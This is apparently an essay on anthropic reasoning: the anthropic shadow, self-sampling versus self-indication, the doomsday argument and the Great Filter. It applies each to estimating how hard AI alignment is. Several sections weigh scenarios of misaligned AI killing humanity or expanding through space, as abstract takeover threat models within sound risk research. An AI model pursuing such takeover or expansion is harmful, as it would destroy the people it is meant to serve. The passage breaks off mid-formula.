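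Next, Thomas replaces the coin with a supervolcano. On his simplified Earth, one person lives in each generation until extinction. Before each generation, the supervolcano may erupt (heads), and the eruption may be fatal (a bark). Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies the Earth's geological record. She finds a certain frequency of eruptions, none of them fatal. Like Jacob, she should conclude that the chance of an eruption is close to the frequency she found.

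Jack lives on Earth at the same time as Jill. He has the same record but, unlike her, could never have discovered a fatal eruption in it. If the anthropic shadow makes any difference, they should reach different conclusions.

Thomas argues that they shouldn't. Jack and Jill can share almost everything they know: how eruptions work, how deadly they are, the history of both planets, and the fact that both of them exist. They differ only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". This difference would matter only if "I am Jack" were more probable at some rates of eruption than at others, given all the facts they share. But given those facts, each of them could only be Jack or Jill, and the natural view is that these two possibilities are equally likely at every rate. Jack knows that the Earth escaped because he has learned that he lives there, not simply by reflecting, and for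 all he could have known beforehand, he might have been Jill.

This leads Thomas to three claims about events with, say, a 10% chance of ending all life:

- (A) Life's long survival is evidence that such events are rare.
- (B) Once someone has taken that survival into account, the frequency of past events is evidence that the true rate is higher than the frequency.
- (C) The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a rate close to the frequency in it.

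For example, suppose Jack, in the anthropic shadow model, looks back on eleven periods and finds one eruption, which his ancestors survived. The chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%. Jack wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2, as in the example that gave the factor of 5.5, or 1/11, as his record suggests.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Which it favours |
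|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow, and taken alone it favours the higher rate. But if half of all periods had an eruption and nine in ten eruptions were fatal, a planet would almost never survive eleven periods. Combining the middle row with the planet's survival favours 1/11 by 72 to 1. Jack would have got the same ratio by counting eruptions and ignoring how deadly they were.

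According to Thomas, the mistake is a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how probable a hypothesis was before the latest evidence. Doctors can make the same mistake. Suppose 999 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and a test misses 1% of cases but always clears the healthy. About ten sick people will test negative, along with the one healthy person. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but a person who gets one is still about 91% likely to be ill. Jack's survival corresponds to the high infection rate in this example, because it makes a high eruption rate very improbable before he looks at how many eruptions there were.

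If every eruption is fatal, so that Q is zero, Jack knows without looking at any rocks that there have been none. Ćirković and colleagues would have no confidence in an estimate based on that, but Thomas compares the absence of eruptions to a coin coming up tails 1,000 times in a row. Anyone watching should conclude that the chance of heads is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero is probably slightly too low, but only because a chance can't be less than zero.

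He criticizes Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's estimate of humanity's natural extinction rate in the same way, along with Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate of the average time before vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom took it as given that observers had evolved, and counted only the Earth's late formation as evidence. But the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay in our region are also evidence. Counting them in the ordinary way gives an average of at least 4.5 billion years before decay at the 95% level, compared with at least 2.5 billion by their method. Their attempt to avoid a bias therefore made the universe look more dangerous than the evidence suggests.

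If the effects cancel, the anthropic shadow also no longer supports Turchin's claim that a catastrophe is overdue. One could still be overdue, but the evidence would have to come from geology or climate science.

### When survivorship bias is real

Survivorship bias is a problem in many other cases. In one of Thomas's examples, David finds ten people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is hardly evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because David looked for centenarians and would have found some even if the diet were quite unhealthy.

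Thomas then changes how David picks the ten people. In the new version, David chose them at random when they were young, and all ten lived to 100. If, for illustration, each had a 5% chance of living that long on a good diet and a 0.5% chance on a bad one, then all ten doing so is ten billion times more probable on the good diet. The centenarians may be the same people eating the same food in both versions, but in the first, David was bound to end up with ten survivors whatever the diet did.

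Moss suggested a version of the view that humanity is more like the people David sought out than the people he chose young. In Moss's example, someone outside the universe keeps drawing worlds until one has a blue sky, and shows you only that one. You should then discount the colour of the sky, because a blue one was guaranteed. Crisford replied that this is very different from our situation, especially if there is only one world, because nobody draws another if that world dies.

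AI seems closer to the second story. Most people alive in December 2026 were born before anyone built a capable AI system, and nobody selected our planet because AI had turned out well here. Someone studying a collection of civilizations that had survived AI would need to ask how they were selected, but people who have followed one civilization since before the danger began have no such reason to discount what they see.

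### The premise that a defender can still contest

Thomas's argument depends on the principle that if you know the chance of something, your confidence in it should match that chance. Most people take this for granted. If a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, you should be 40% confident that it will. But it is hard to decide at what point in your thinking your confidence should match the chance.

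Suppose a fair coin decides how many people will ever live, ten if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Jacob is one of them in either case. Before the flip, he should presumably be 50% confident of heads. Now suppose he has forgotten who he is, knows only that he is one of these people, and is 50% confident of heads. Then he remembers that he is Jacob. He had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob if the coin lands heads and a 1 in 100 chance if it lands tails, so remembering is ten to one evidence for heads. He ends up 91% confident of heads, even though the coin is fair.

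So if Jacob reasons this way, he can't match the chance both before and after he remembers who he is. Thomas thinks Jacob should match it after, when he is in the normal situation of knowing who he is. Thomas is not much concerned about what a person with total amnesia should think. He says it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about coins depended on how many people might exist as a result of the toss.

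A defender can disagree and say that your credence should match the chance before you learn who you are. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, so learning who you are would then push you towards thinking that eruptions are common. Thomas admits that his premise is likely to be controversial.

Even then, the defender's argument does not support the original objection. The argument depends on how many people exist in each possible history, not on which histories a person could observe, so it would also apply to Jill on Mars, who could easily have observed the Earth's destruction.

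Crisford reached a similar result by another route. If there are very many inhabited planets, some observers will exist at our stage of history however common catastrophes are, so their existence is no evidence about the catastrophe rate. This restores the anthropic shadow, but only if people compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in their own planet's history, and it's hard to say what counts as the same point for aliens. Comparison with a wider group gives the ordinary estimate plus the doomsday argument, that humanity's future is probably short because otherwise we would be surprisingly early in human history. Crisford concludes that the shadow depends too heavily on an arbitrary choice of comparison group to be reliable. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions are rival rules for such cases and have to be checked separately.

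### How much selection changes the evidence about alignment

Suppose Jill has been watching the development of AI from Mars. She starts with a 50% probability that alignment is hard and accepts the survival chances from the earlier example about today. When she sees that people are still there, she lowers that probability to 49.8%. People on Earth with the same information should do the same. Their inability to observe their own extinction gives them no reason to go back to 50%.

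The two sides are only 0.2 percentage points apart today. On the earlier figures, the gap would widen to 9 points after a year alongside AI that could kill everyone, and to 45 points after a decade of superintelligence. People who dismiss today's clean record as evidence because of observation selection are nearly right, but their reason is weak. The better reason is that AI has probably been too weak to kill everyone.

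The cancellation also rules out a correction in the pessimistic direction. Suppose that a serious AI accident had a 90% chance of killing everyone, like the eruption in the anthropic shadow model, and that people had survived one such accident in each of two of the past ten years. Someone who corrected for the anthropic shadow would raise the yearly chance of an accident from 20% to about 71%, because at that rate survivors would expect to see accidents in two years out of ten. Thomas's argument implies that the estimate should stay at about 20%, though two accidents are too few to make it precise.

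Thomas says Jack should be confident in his estimate only if he has many generations of records. One year of survival favours a 1% yearly chance of extinction over a 10% chance by only 1.1 to 1, whereas fifty years would favour it by about 117 to 1. Humanity has probably not yet survived even one year with AI capable of killing everyone.

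## Checking the result under self-sampling and self-indication

Thomas's argument that the two effects cancel assumes that you should match your confidence to the known chances after you have learned who you are. Anyone who rejects that assumption needs another rule for reasoning about their own existence. Philosophers have mostly debated two such rules, self-sampling and self-indication. These give very different answers to some questions, so this section works out what each implies about survival.

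### Drawing a world, then an observer

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, use a thought experiment to compare the two rules. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you have to infer how the coin landed after finding that your room is among the first ten.

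Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom (2002) develops at length in *Anthropic Bias*, you reason as if you were a random pick from your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself as a draw from. You first draw a world according to its ordinary probability, skipping any world in which the class is empty, and then draw one member of the class from that world. If the class is everyone God creates, the person you draw is certain to be in one of the first ten rooms under heads and has a one in a hundred chance of being there under tails. Being in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1.

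The self-indication assumption (SIA) changes the first draw by making a world more likely the more observers it contains. You therefore favour tails by 100 to 1 before you look at your room number. Seeing a low number then brings you back to even odds.

In symbols, let P be the ordinary probability of a world, N the number of people in it who belong to your reference class, and n the number of those who have the same evidence as you. The weight of each world is

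SSA: P × n / N

SIA: P × N × n / N = P × n

and dividing each weight by the total turns it into a probability. N cancels under SIA. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that the choice of class then makes no difference, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence. Under SSA the choice can decide the answer. If you count only people in the first ten rooms, n equals N in both worlds and the coin stays at 50%.

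The rules also differ over the alternative to your being here. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), which applies both rules to the search for aliens, explains that under SSA the alternative is that the draw picks another member of the class, while under SIA it is that you don't exist.

### The Cold War under both rules

Jessica Taylor applied the two rules to nuclear war in a 2023 post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. Taylor had expected SSA to support the anthropic shadow in a universe with only one inhabited world, but the calculation showed that it does not.

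In Taylor's example, a cold war may or may not happen, and the latent risk of nuclear war may be high or low, which makes four equally likely kinds of world. A cold war has a 99% chance of killing everyone if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives.

If there are 100 worlds of each kind, someone who lives after a cold war can rule out the 200 worlds that never had one, and the 99 high-risk and 10 low-risk worlds that did not survive it. That leaves one high-risk world and 90 low-risk ones. Under SSA, a random person in any of the remaining worlds has the same 50% chance of living after the cold war, so the odds stay at 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. The probability of high risk therefore falls from 50% to 1.1%.

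SIA gets to 1.1% from a different starting point. Extinct worlds have half as many people as surviving ones, and most extinct worlds are high-risk, so SIA puts the probability of high risk at 43.6% before taking into account when the observer lives. The worlds that remain after the crossing-out all have two billion people, so SIA gives them the same extra weight, and the odds are again 90 to 1.

Taylor concludes that the two rules give different answers only if the worlds that remain possible given the evidence have different populations. The exact survival chances don't matter, because both rules combine them in the same way. She suggests that people who still believe in the shadow should write down their own rule precisely enough to test it on other puzzles.

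The post also includes an objection from Michael Vassar. A nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, who would rebuild. If the risk were high, most people would therefore live after at least one such war, and we should expect to find traces of it in the ground. We find none, which is evidence against high risk even if we accept the anthropic shadow.

### One danger, many Earths

The agreement weakens if the universe contains many Earths. Suppose every Earth goes through a cold war and they all share the same level of risk, high or low. If the risk is high, nearly all of them are destroyed, but in a large enough universe some survive either way.

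For every billion people who live before the danger, about 10 million live after it if the risk is high, and 900 million if it is low. Under SIA, the odds are the ratio of these two numbers, so they stay at 90 to 1 in favor of low risk. Under SSA, they depend on the share of all people who live after the danger. If the reference class includes everyone, that share is 0.01/1.01, or 0.0099, at high risk and 0.9/1.9, or 0.474, at low risk, which gives odds of about 48 to 1. These odds are lower because the low-risk universe has nearly twice as many people, so under SSA you are less likely to be any particular one of them.

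If we restrict the reference class to people who live after the danger, everyone in it has survived, whether the risk was high or low, so surviving is no evidence about the risk.

| Rule | One Earth | Very many Earths with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| SSA, counting everyone | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| SSA, counting only people after the danger | 90 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The bottom right-hand corner is the anthropic shadow, which requires both the narrow class and many Earths. With only one Earth, a high-risk universe usually has nobody in the narrow class, so finding someone there is still strong evidence of low risk. The odds for low risk are about 10 to 1 with ten Earths and 1.6 to 1 with a hundred, and with a thousand the evidence almost disappears.

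Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, proves a similar result about the origin of life. If there is only one planet, an observer on it learns from their own existence that life is fairly likely to arise, and they learn the same amount under SSA and SIA. Barlow calls this somewhat remarkable, since the observer could not have found that they did not exist. As the number of planets grows without limit, the amount an observer learns from existing shrinks to nothing under SSA but stays the same under SIA.

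The anthropic shadow also arises only if the risk is the same everywhere. If half the Earths in one universe are high-risk and half are low-risk, survivors on low-risk Earths outnumber survivors on high-risk Earths by 90 to 1. Someone who counts only survivors should then put the odds that they live on a low-risk Earth at 90 to 1.

### Whether anyone can defend so narrow a class

One reason to prefer a narrow reference class is that wide ones lead to the doomsday argument, which many people find absurd. Crisford notes in *Against Anthropic Shadow* that Bostrom himself wrote that such arguments might lead a reasonable person to choose a narrower class. But Bostrom also thought that a conclusion is scientifically respectable only if it holds when the class is varied within limits. Crisford argues that the anthropic shadow fails this test because it depends on an extremely narrow class, whereas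 the doomsday argument fails because it depends on a wide one.

Neal objects to choosing a reference class at all. Bostrom compares the choice to choosing a prior probability, on which reasonable people can differ. Neal answers that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which shouldn't affect anyone's view of the facts.

Neal also tests narrow reference classes by imagining pairs of companions who share all their information and asking whether they reach the same conclusion. Thomas's Jack and Jill can serve as the model. Suppose there are 1,000 Earths, each paired with a Martian who is safe whatever happens. About 10 Earths survive if the risk is high, and about 900 if it is low.

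A survivor on Earth who counts only survivors learns nothing from having a Martian friend, since every survivor has one, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The Martian, who counts only Martians, knows that 10 in 1,000 of them have a living friend on Earth if the risk is high, and 900 in 1,000 if it is low. That makes the odds 90 to 1 in favor of low risk. The two have the same evidence but will still disagree, however long they talk. If both count Martians and survivors together, they agree on 48 to 1. Under SIA they agree on 90 to 1 whichever reference class they use.

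The narrow class does badly, but SSA with a wide class has problems too. Barlow describes a universe with two zones. Everyone knows how common life is in zone A, but a coin toss decided whether it is rare or common in zone B. Suppose life arises on one planet in 1,000 in zone A, and on either one in 1,000 or one in ten in zone B. An SSA observer who doesn't know their location gives each possibility 50%. On learning that they live in zone A, they become 98% confident that life in zone B is rare, although they have found out nothing about zone B. An SIA observer who learns the same thing doesn't reach this conclusion.

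The usual objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. In the story, two theories are equally plausible, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. The philosopher accepts SIA, so he considers the first theory a trillion times more likely. He would keep believing it despite almost any contrary experiment, because experimenters make mistakes more often than once in a trillion. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive. But *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

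We can learn from survival without settling this dispute. The two rules agree if there is only one Earth. If there are very many, SSA still gives 48 to 1 when the reference class includes everyone. Adding people whose existence doesn't depend on the outcome brings SSA closer to SIA. If ten billion people live regardless of the outcome for every billion who would live after the danger, SSA gives 83 to 1.

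### Hard and easy alignment in place of nuclear risk

The same calculation works for AI. Suppose alignment is hard in the high-risk worlds and easy in the low-risk ones, and that AI capable of killing everyone has arrived and the danger has passed. If the chance of extinction was 99% with hard alignment and 10% with easy alignment, and there is only one Earth, both rules lower the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 1.1%.

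Those figures are far too extreme for December 2026. The table below uses the three earlier cases and assumes very many Earths, with equal numbers of people before and after the danger. Each entry is the probability that alignment is hard, starting from a prior of 50%.

| Situation | SIA | SSA, counting everyone | SSA, counting only survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 49.8% | 49.9% | 50% |
| One year of AI able to kill everyone | 41% | 45% | 50% |
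| A decade of superintelligence | 5% | 9% | 50% |

The choice of anthropic rule hardly matters today, because our survival so far barely changes the estimate of how hard alignment is under any of them. The choice would matter if we had survived a decade of superintelligence, though our survival would still be evidence about alignment's difficulty unless we counted only survivors.

The anthropic shadow requires the risk to be the same for every civilization, and alignment meets this condition better than nuclear risk does. The risk of nuclear war depends on politics, which could vary from planet to planet. The difficulty of aligning a powerful AI may depend mostly on mathematics and on how learning systems work, which would be the same everywhere. But other civilizations might have started with AI designs that are easier or harder to align than ours. Survivors would then be more common where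 alignment is easier, and survival would again be evidence even for someone who counts only survivors.

Taylor's example leaves out people who live through the danger, which is a bigger omission for AI than for the Cold War. Most people who would live alongside superintelligence for a decade were alive before it, so they can't be sorted cleanly into a "before" group and an "after" group. Bostrom's later version of SSA in *Anthropic Bias* can handle this because it draws from moments in observers' lives instead of whole observers. If the class covers the century before superintelligence and the decade after it, with a constant population, SSA gives 5.4% for the last row of the table. This is close to the SIA figure because most of the moments in the class come before the danger.

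The other simplification is more serious. In Taylor's example the danger is over, so all the surviving worlds have the same population. The danger from AI isn't over, and on average, worlds where alignment is hard will have fewer people in future than worlds where it is easy. SSA and SIA disagree exactly when the worlds that are still possible differ in population, as they do here. They then disagree about the size of the future, which is the question the doomsday argument addresses.

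### Neal's alternative

Neal would drop both assumptions. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning, is to take into account everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but to use only the fact that somebody with those memories exists. You leave out the further fact that this somebody is you. ("Indexical" information is information about which person, place or time is yours.)

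Neal illustrates the rule with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. Each subject sits in a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that somebody got this sequence, 20 subjects become about seven times as likely as one. Neal thinks this is wrong. In his view, your particular sequence shouldn't matter, and the fact that you were recruited should make 20 subjects 20 times as likely as one.

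Using all your memories gives the right answer. You know that someone with your hair colour, your taste in music and everything else you remember about yourself recorded the sequence. The chance that any given subject fits this description is tiny, so the chance that at least one of 20 subjects fits it is almost exactly 20 times as large.

The same reasoning applies to survival. Nine hundred surviving Earths are 90 times as likely as ten to contain a person with exactly your memories, so the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. Neal's rule usually agrees with SIA, as it does here, and it never requires a reference class.

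Neal's rule works only if the universe is small enough that your exact memories probably occur only once. In a vast enough universe, someone with your memories would almost certainly exist at either level of risk, and the odds would go back to 1 to 1. But the same problem would affect all evidence, because someone in such a universe would also have your memory of any laboratory result, whether or not the result was right. Neal mostly restricts his rule to smaller universes and warns against trusting thought experiments that rely on fantastic assumptions.

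### Whether our evolution shows that intelligence is easy to build

Shulman and Bostrom asked a related question about AI. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should be able to do so before long. The obvious objection is that every evolved civilization will find that evolution produced it, even if evolution almost never produces intelligence.

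They compare an easy hypothesis, on which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, with a hard one, on which it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Suppose the universe is big enough for intelligence to appear somewhere in either case. SSA with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class then gives no update, since every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. SIA multiplies the odds in favour of the easy hypothesis by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

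The rules' answers differ far more on this question than on survival. Nobody in the class of evolved beings lived before their own evolution, so even this natural-looking class is as narrow as the survivors-only class. For AI, a natural class includes the people who lived before the danger, so under SSA we can learn from living later than they did.

Shulman and Bostrom didn't want to rely on SIA alone, so they looked for evidence that observers were not bound to find. Intelligence had to evolve among our own ancestors for us to be here, but it didn't have to evolve in other lineages. Our last common ancestor with octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since developed memory and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines also split from ours long ago, are clever too. This suggests that evolution can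 get from simple nerves to fairly complex brains without extraordinary luck. It leaves open whether such luck was needed to evolve the nerves themselves or to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence.

The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose intelligence needed several steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happened in time, the steps would tend to be spread fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period. The Earth seems to have had about a billion years left when humans appeared, which is too long a gap if there were many such steps. With seven steps, only 21% of the successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as ours did. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one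 of these steps happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But humans took more than four billion years to appear, which is evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the argument from evolution, while SSA gives it perhaps moderate support. Since then, engineers have produced much more direct evidence about how hard intelligence is to build. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts based on expert surveys, prediction markets and trends in computing power, all of which have moved towards earlier dates. The market and computing-power forecasts centred on the 2030s at the start of 2026, and some heads of leading AI laboratories expected human-level AI within one to four years.

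## What the size of the future and the empty sky add

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) lead to nearly the same conclusions about what we can learn from past survival, but to different conclusions about how long humanity will last. This difference matters for alignment because far more people may live in the future if alignment is easy than if it is hard.

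### The doomsday argument

About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the number who will ever live is either 200 billion, because everyone dies soon, or 200 trillion, because alignment succeeds and humanity spreads.

Under SSA, with everyone who ever lives in the reference class, your chance of having any particular place in the order of births, such as the 100 billionth, is 1 in 200 billion if doom is near and 1 in 200 trillion if it isn't. Your birth rank therefore favours doom by 1,000 to 1. If p is the probability you gave to doom beforehand, it becomes

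P(doom | birth rank) = p / (p + (1 − p) / 1,000)

Someone who starts at 50% ends at 99.9%, and even someone who starts at 1% ends at 91%.

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie introduced this doomsday argument. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) uses the same two totals to show how SIA cancels the argument. SIA first multiplies the odds of the long future by 1,000, because that future contains 1,000 times as many people. Learning your birth rank then divides the odds by 1,000, which returns you to your original estimate.

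The shift under SSA comes from how early we are among all the people who will ever live, rather than from our survival so far. If the total is 200 trillion, we are among the first 0.05%. Someone in 1800 comparing the same two totals would also have found odds of 1,000 to 1 for doom, and humanity's survival in the two centuries since doesn't change those odds. Survival matters here only because it rules out totals smaller than the number of people already born.

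The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made a similar argument about time. If our species is 200,000 years old and we are living at a random moment in its history, there is a 95% chance that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. That would make extinction from AI in the next decade unlikely. But Olum objects that our species' age is irrelevant to many of the possible causes of its destruction, because people have only recently become able to destroy themselves.

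### From an early end to hard alignment

If the doomsday argument works, humanity will probably end early, but that could happen for reasons other than hard alignment, such as a war. Suppose the chance of an early end is 90% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy. For someone who starts with even odds that alignment is hard, SSA raises the probability of an early end from 50% to 99.9%, but it raises the probability that alignment is hard only to 90%.

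That is still a likelihood ratio of almost 9 to 1 in favour of hard alignment, whereas our survival so far favours easy alignment by about 1.01 to 1. Anyone who accepts the doomsday argument should therefore give it much more weight than the record of AI so far.

According to Olum, Bostrom holds that the argument fails if there are many civilizations, some short-lived and some long-lived. In that case, you should start out expecting to be in a long-lived one, and learning that you were born early only cancels that expectation. Olum thinks it very strange that our prospects should depend on aliens who could never affect us.

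But this doesn't help much if alignment is equally hard for everyone. With very many civilizations and the same figures as before, the probability of an early end for humanity under SSA is 82% instead of 99.9%. The probability that alignment is hard is still 90%, because a universe where alignment is easy has far more people, so a smaller share of them live as early as we do.

### Objections to both rules

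SSA's answers depend on the choice of reference class. Olum imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong in your reference class, you should be nearly certain of heads, and if they don't, you should stay at 50%. So your confidence in heads depends on whether chimpanzees are clever enough to belong in the class, even though you already know you aren't one.

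In another of Olum's examples, adapted from Bostrom, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth but leave survivors. Humanity resolves to colonize space if, and only if, the star explodes. If colonization would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000, the doomsday argument lowers the chance of an explosion from 90% to under 1%. This holds even if the star has already exploded and its light hasn't reached us yet. By the same reasoning, people could make it more likely that alignment is easy by resolving to have enormous families if they survive and learn that it was hard.

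The main objection to SIA is still that it supports the presumptuous philosopher's trillion-to-one confidence in the more populous theory. Olum agrees with the philosopher if the two theories are otherwise about equally likely. If both kinds of universe existed, everyone would accept that they probably lived in the larger kind, and Olum thinks we should treat possible observers like actual ones.

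He also suggests that we should perhaps give a theory a lower starting probability the larger the universe it proposes. Most people wouldn't give a stranger a dollar for a promise of $10 million tomorrow, so they must think the chance of getting the money is below one in ten million. A similar discount could cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion. But if we also applied it to humanity's future, a total of 200 trillion people would start out 1,000 times less likely than 200 billion, which would restore the doomsday argument.

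Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, rejects the doomsday argument without relying on SIA. He uses the same principle as in his case against the anthropic shadow, that once you know who you are, your confidence should match the known chances. In his example, there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out after 100 billion people and a 50% chance that it lasts until there have been 100 quadrillion. Thomas says that if you learn you are the 70 billionth person, you should be 50% confident of the early end. It follows that before you knew anything about who you were, you should have been almost certain of the long future. As with the forgetful Jacob, he isn't much concerned about what you should believe in such an exotic state.

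The difficulty of alignment isn't the result of a coin toss, so there may be no known chance for our probabilities to match. Thomas says that whether the doomsday argument works in such cases depends on what people mean when they call two hypotheses equally likely. It works if they mean equally likely to someone who doesn't know their own place in history. But we normally judge how likely things are while knowing who and when we are, and the argument doesn't work if "equally likely" is meant that way.

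Estimates of alignment difficulty are of this second kind. Researchers like Hubinger know that they live near the start of the AI era when they make these estimates. To multiply their odds by 1,000, we would need some reason to think they meant to leave that knowledge out.

Thomas admits to one remaining problem. If the long future contained a million exact copies of everyone in the short one, his principle would make you extremely confident of the long future. He accepts this, but calls it the least satisfying part of his view.

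### A recent defence of the doomsday factor

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, come down on the other side. They propose a rule that Neal had mentioned but not adopted. Neal's own rule uses only the fact that somebody with your memories exists. Brewer and colleagues multiply the probability of that by the probability that you are the one picked from all N people. For someone with birth rank k, the result is

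ε × 1/N if N is at least k, and 0 otherwise

where ε is the tiny chance that the person born in that place has all your other characteristics. A larger N doesn't make it more likely that you exist, because only one person can be the 100 billionth. The factor 1/N remains, and so do the odds of 1,000 to 1 for an early end.

Brewer and colleagues describe this factor as relatively modest and say strong evidence from elsewhere can outweigh it. That is fair if the possible totals are close together, but a factor of 1,000 is hard to outweigh with the evidence anyone has about alignment.

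They also argue that the reference class only appears to be a problem. If you count all members of the genus Homo instead of only Homo sapiens, you learn about the total for the genus, and the two results are consistent. The class only has to be large enough for the question. This may not settle the matter for AI, where a future with few humans might contain an enormous number of artificial minds.

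Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines a related argument based on our importance instead of our birth rank. If a long future depends on what we do now, we might be among the most important people who will ever live. That would be surprising, so we have a reason to doubt that there will be a long future. Mogensen says this version doesn't share the birth-rank argument's crucial flaw, but that we can still resist its conclusion.

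### The Great Filter

No alien civilization or AI has reached us or visibly rebuilt nearby stars. The economist Robin Hanson concluded from this that something makes it extremely unlikely for dead matter to turn into a civilization that spreads through space, and he called it the Great Filter. The filter could be early, meaning a step we have already passed, such as the origin of life, or late, meaning it is still ahead of us.

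Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that SIA favours a late filter. Hanson's blog post *Very Bad News* reproduces her diagram of three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonization in the third. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three do in the third. Three of the five planets at our stage are therefore in the world with the late filter, so if the worlds were equally likely to begin with, SIA raises the probability of a late filter from 33% to 60%. With a million planets in each world and one getting through each filter, the probability would be almost 100%. Hanson said that he had drastically increased his estimate of the risk to humanity.

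*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, also by Grace, discusses why SIA cancels the first doomsday argument but creates a second one. In the first argument, the extra people all live later than we do, so once you know your birth rank, none of them could be you. In the second, they live on other planets at the same stage as ours, and you could have been any of them.

A runaway AI doesn't fit this story, as Grace explains in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. An AI that killed its makers and then reshaped everything within reach would have passed the whole filter. If one had appeared near us earlier, we should see the changes it made. So if we are about to build one, we are the first in our part of the universe, and the whole filter is behind us. SIA counts heavily against that, so the dangers ahead that it points to don't include AI that would spread visibly.

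This applies to aligned AI as well. Suppose nearly every civilization at our stage meets the same fate, and we give 40% to aligned AI that spreads, 40% to misaligned AI that spreads, and 20% to something that stops civilizations from spreading at all. Suppose also that, given the empty sky, the no-spreading possibility allows 1,000 civilizations at our stage for every one that the others allow. SIA then raises the probability of no spreading from 20% to 99.6%. Aligned and misaligned AI each fall to 0.2%, so the odds between them are still even.

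The title of Grace's post is therefore more reassuring than its argument. AI could kill everyone and then break down, or never leave the planet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a proposal by Garrett that AI destroys or destabilizes civilizations before they can settle a second planet. If hard alignment usually leads to that outcome, then under SIA the empty sky is evidence that alignment is hard. If civilizations stay on their home planets for some unrelated reason, the empty sky is only weak evidence about alignment.

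Under SSA, Grace finds that whether we should expect to cause an AI explosion depends on whether AIs belong in the reference class. If they do, we should strongly expect not to cause one, since it would make us very early among all observers. If they don't, we should strongly expect to cause one, because it would keep the number of future humans small.

### How much the empty sky can show

Grace's argument depends on AI expansion being visible. A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* points out that people can only exist where such an AI hasn't arrived yet. If it travels at almost the speed of light, it arrives soon after the first light from its expansion, so hardly anyone sees it coming. A slower AI would be visible for longer. If we ignore the expansion of space, an AI that sets out from a billion light years away at 90% of the speed of light would be visible for about 110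 million years before it arrived. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* raises the possibility that AI expands quietly by sending out small probes and archives.

The argument also depends mostly on SIA. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* notes that estimates of how often life begins range over more than 200 orders of magnitude. We could easily be alone because life is rare, so an empty sky by itself is only weak evidence of a late filter. The essay also objects that SIA favours any hypothesis with huge numbers of people like us, including the hypothesis that an advanced civilization is simulating us, and such a civilization would have made it through the filter.

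### Expansion that leaves no observers

In June 2026 the astronomer David Kipping modelled what would happen if some civilizations started an expansion that made every galaxy it reached unable to produce observers like us. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, doesn't assume that anyone could see it. The share of galaxies it has reached by today is

f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

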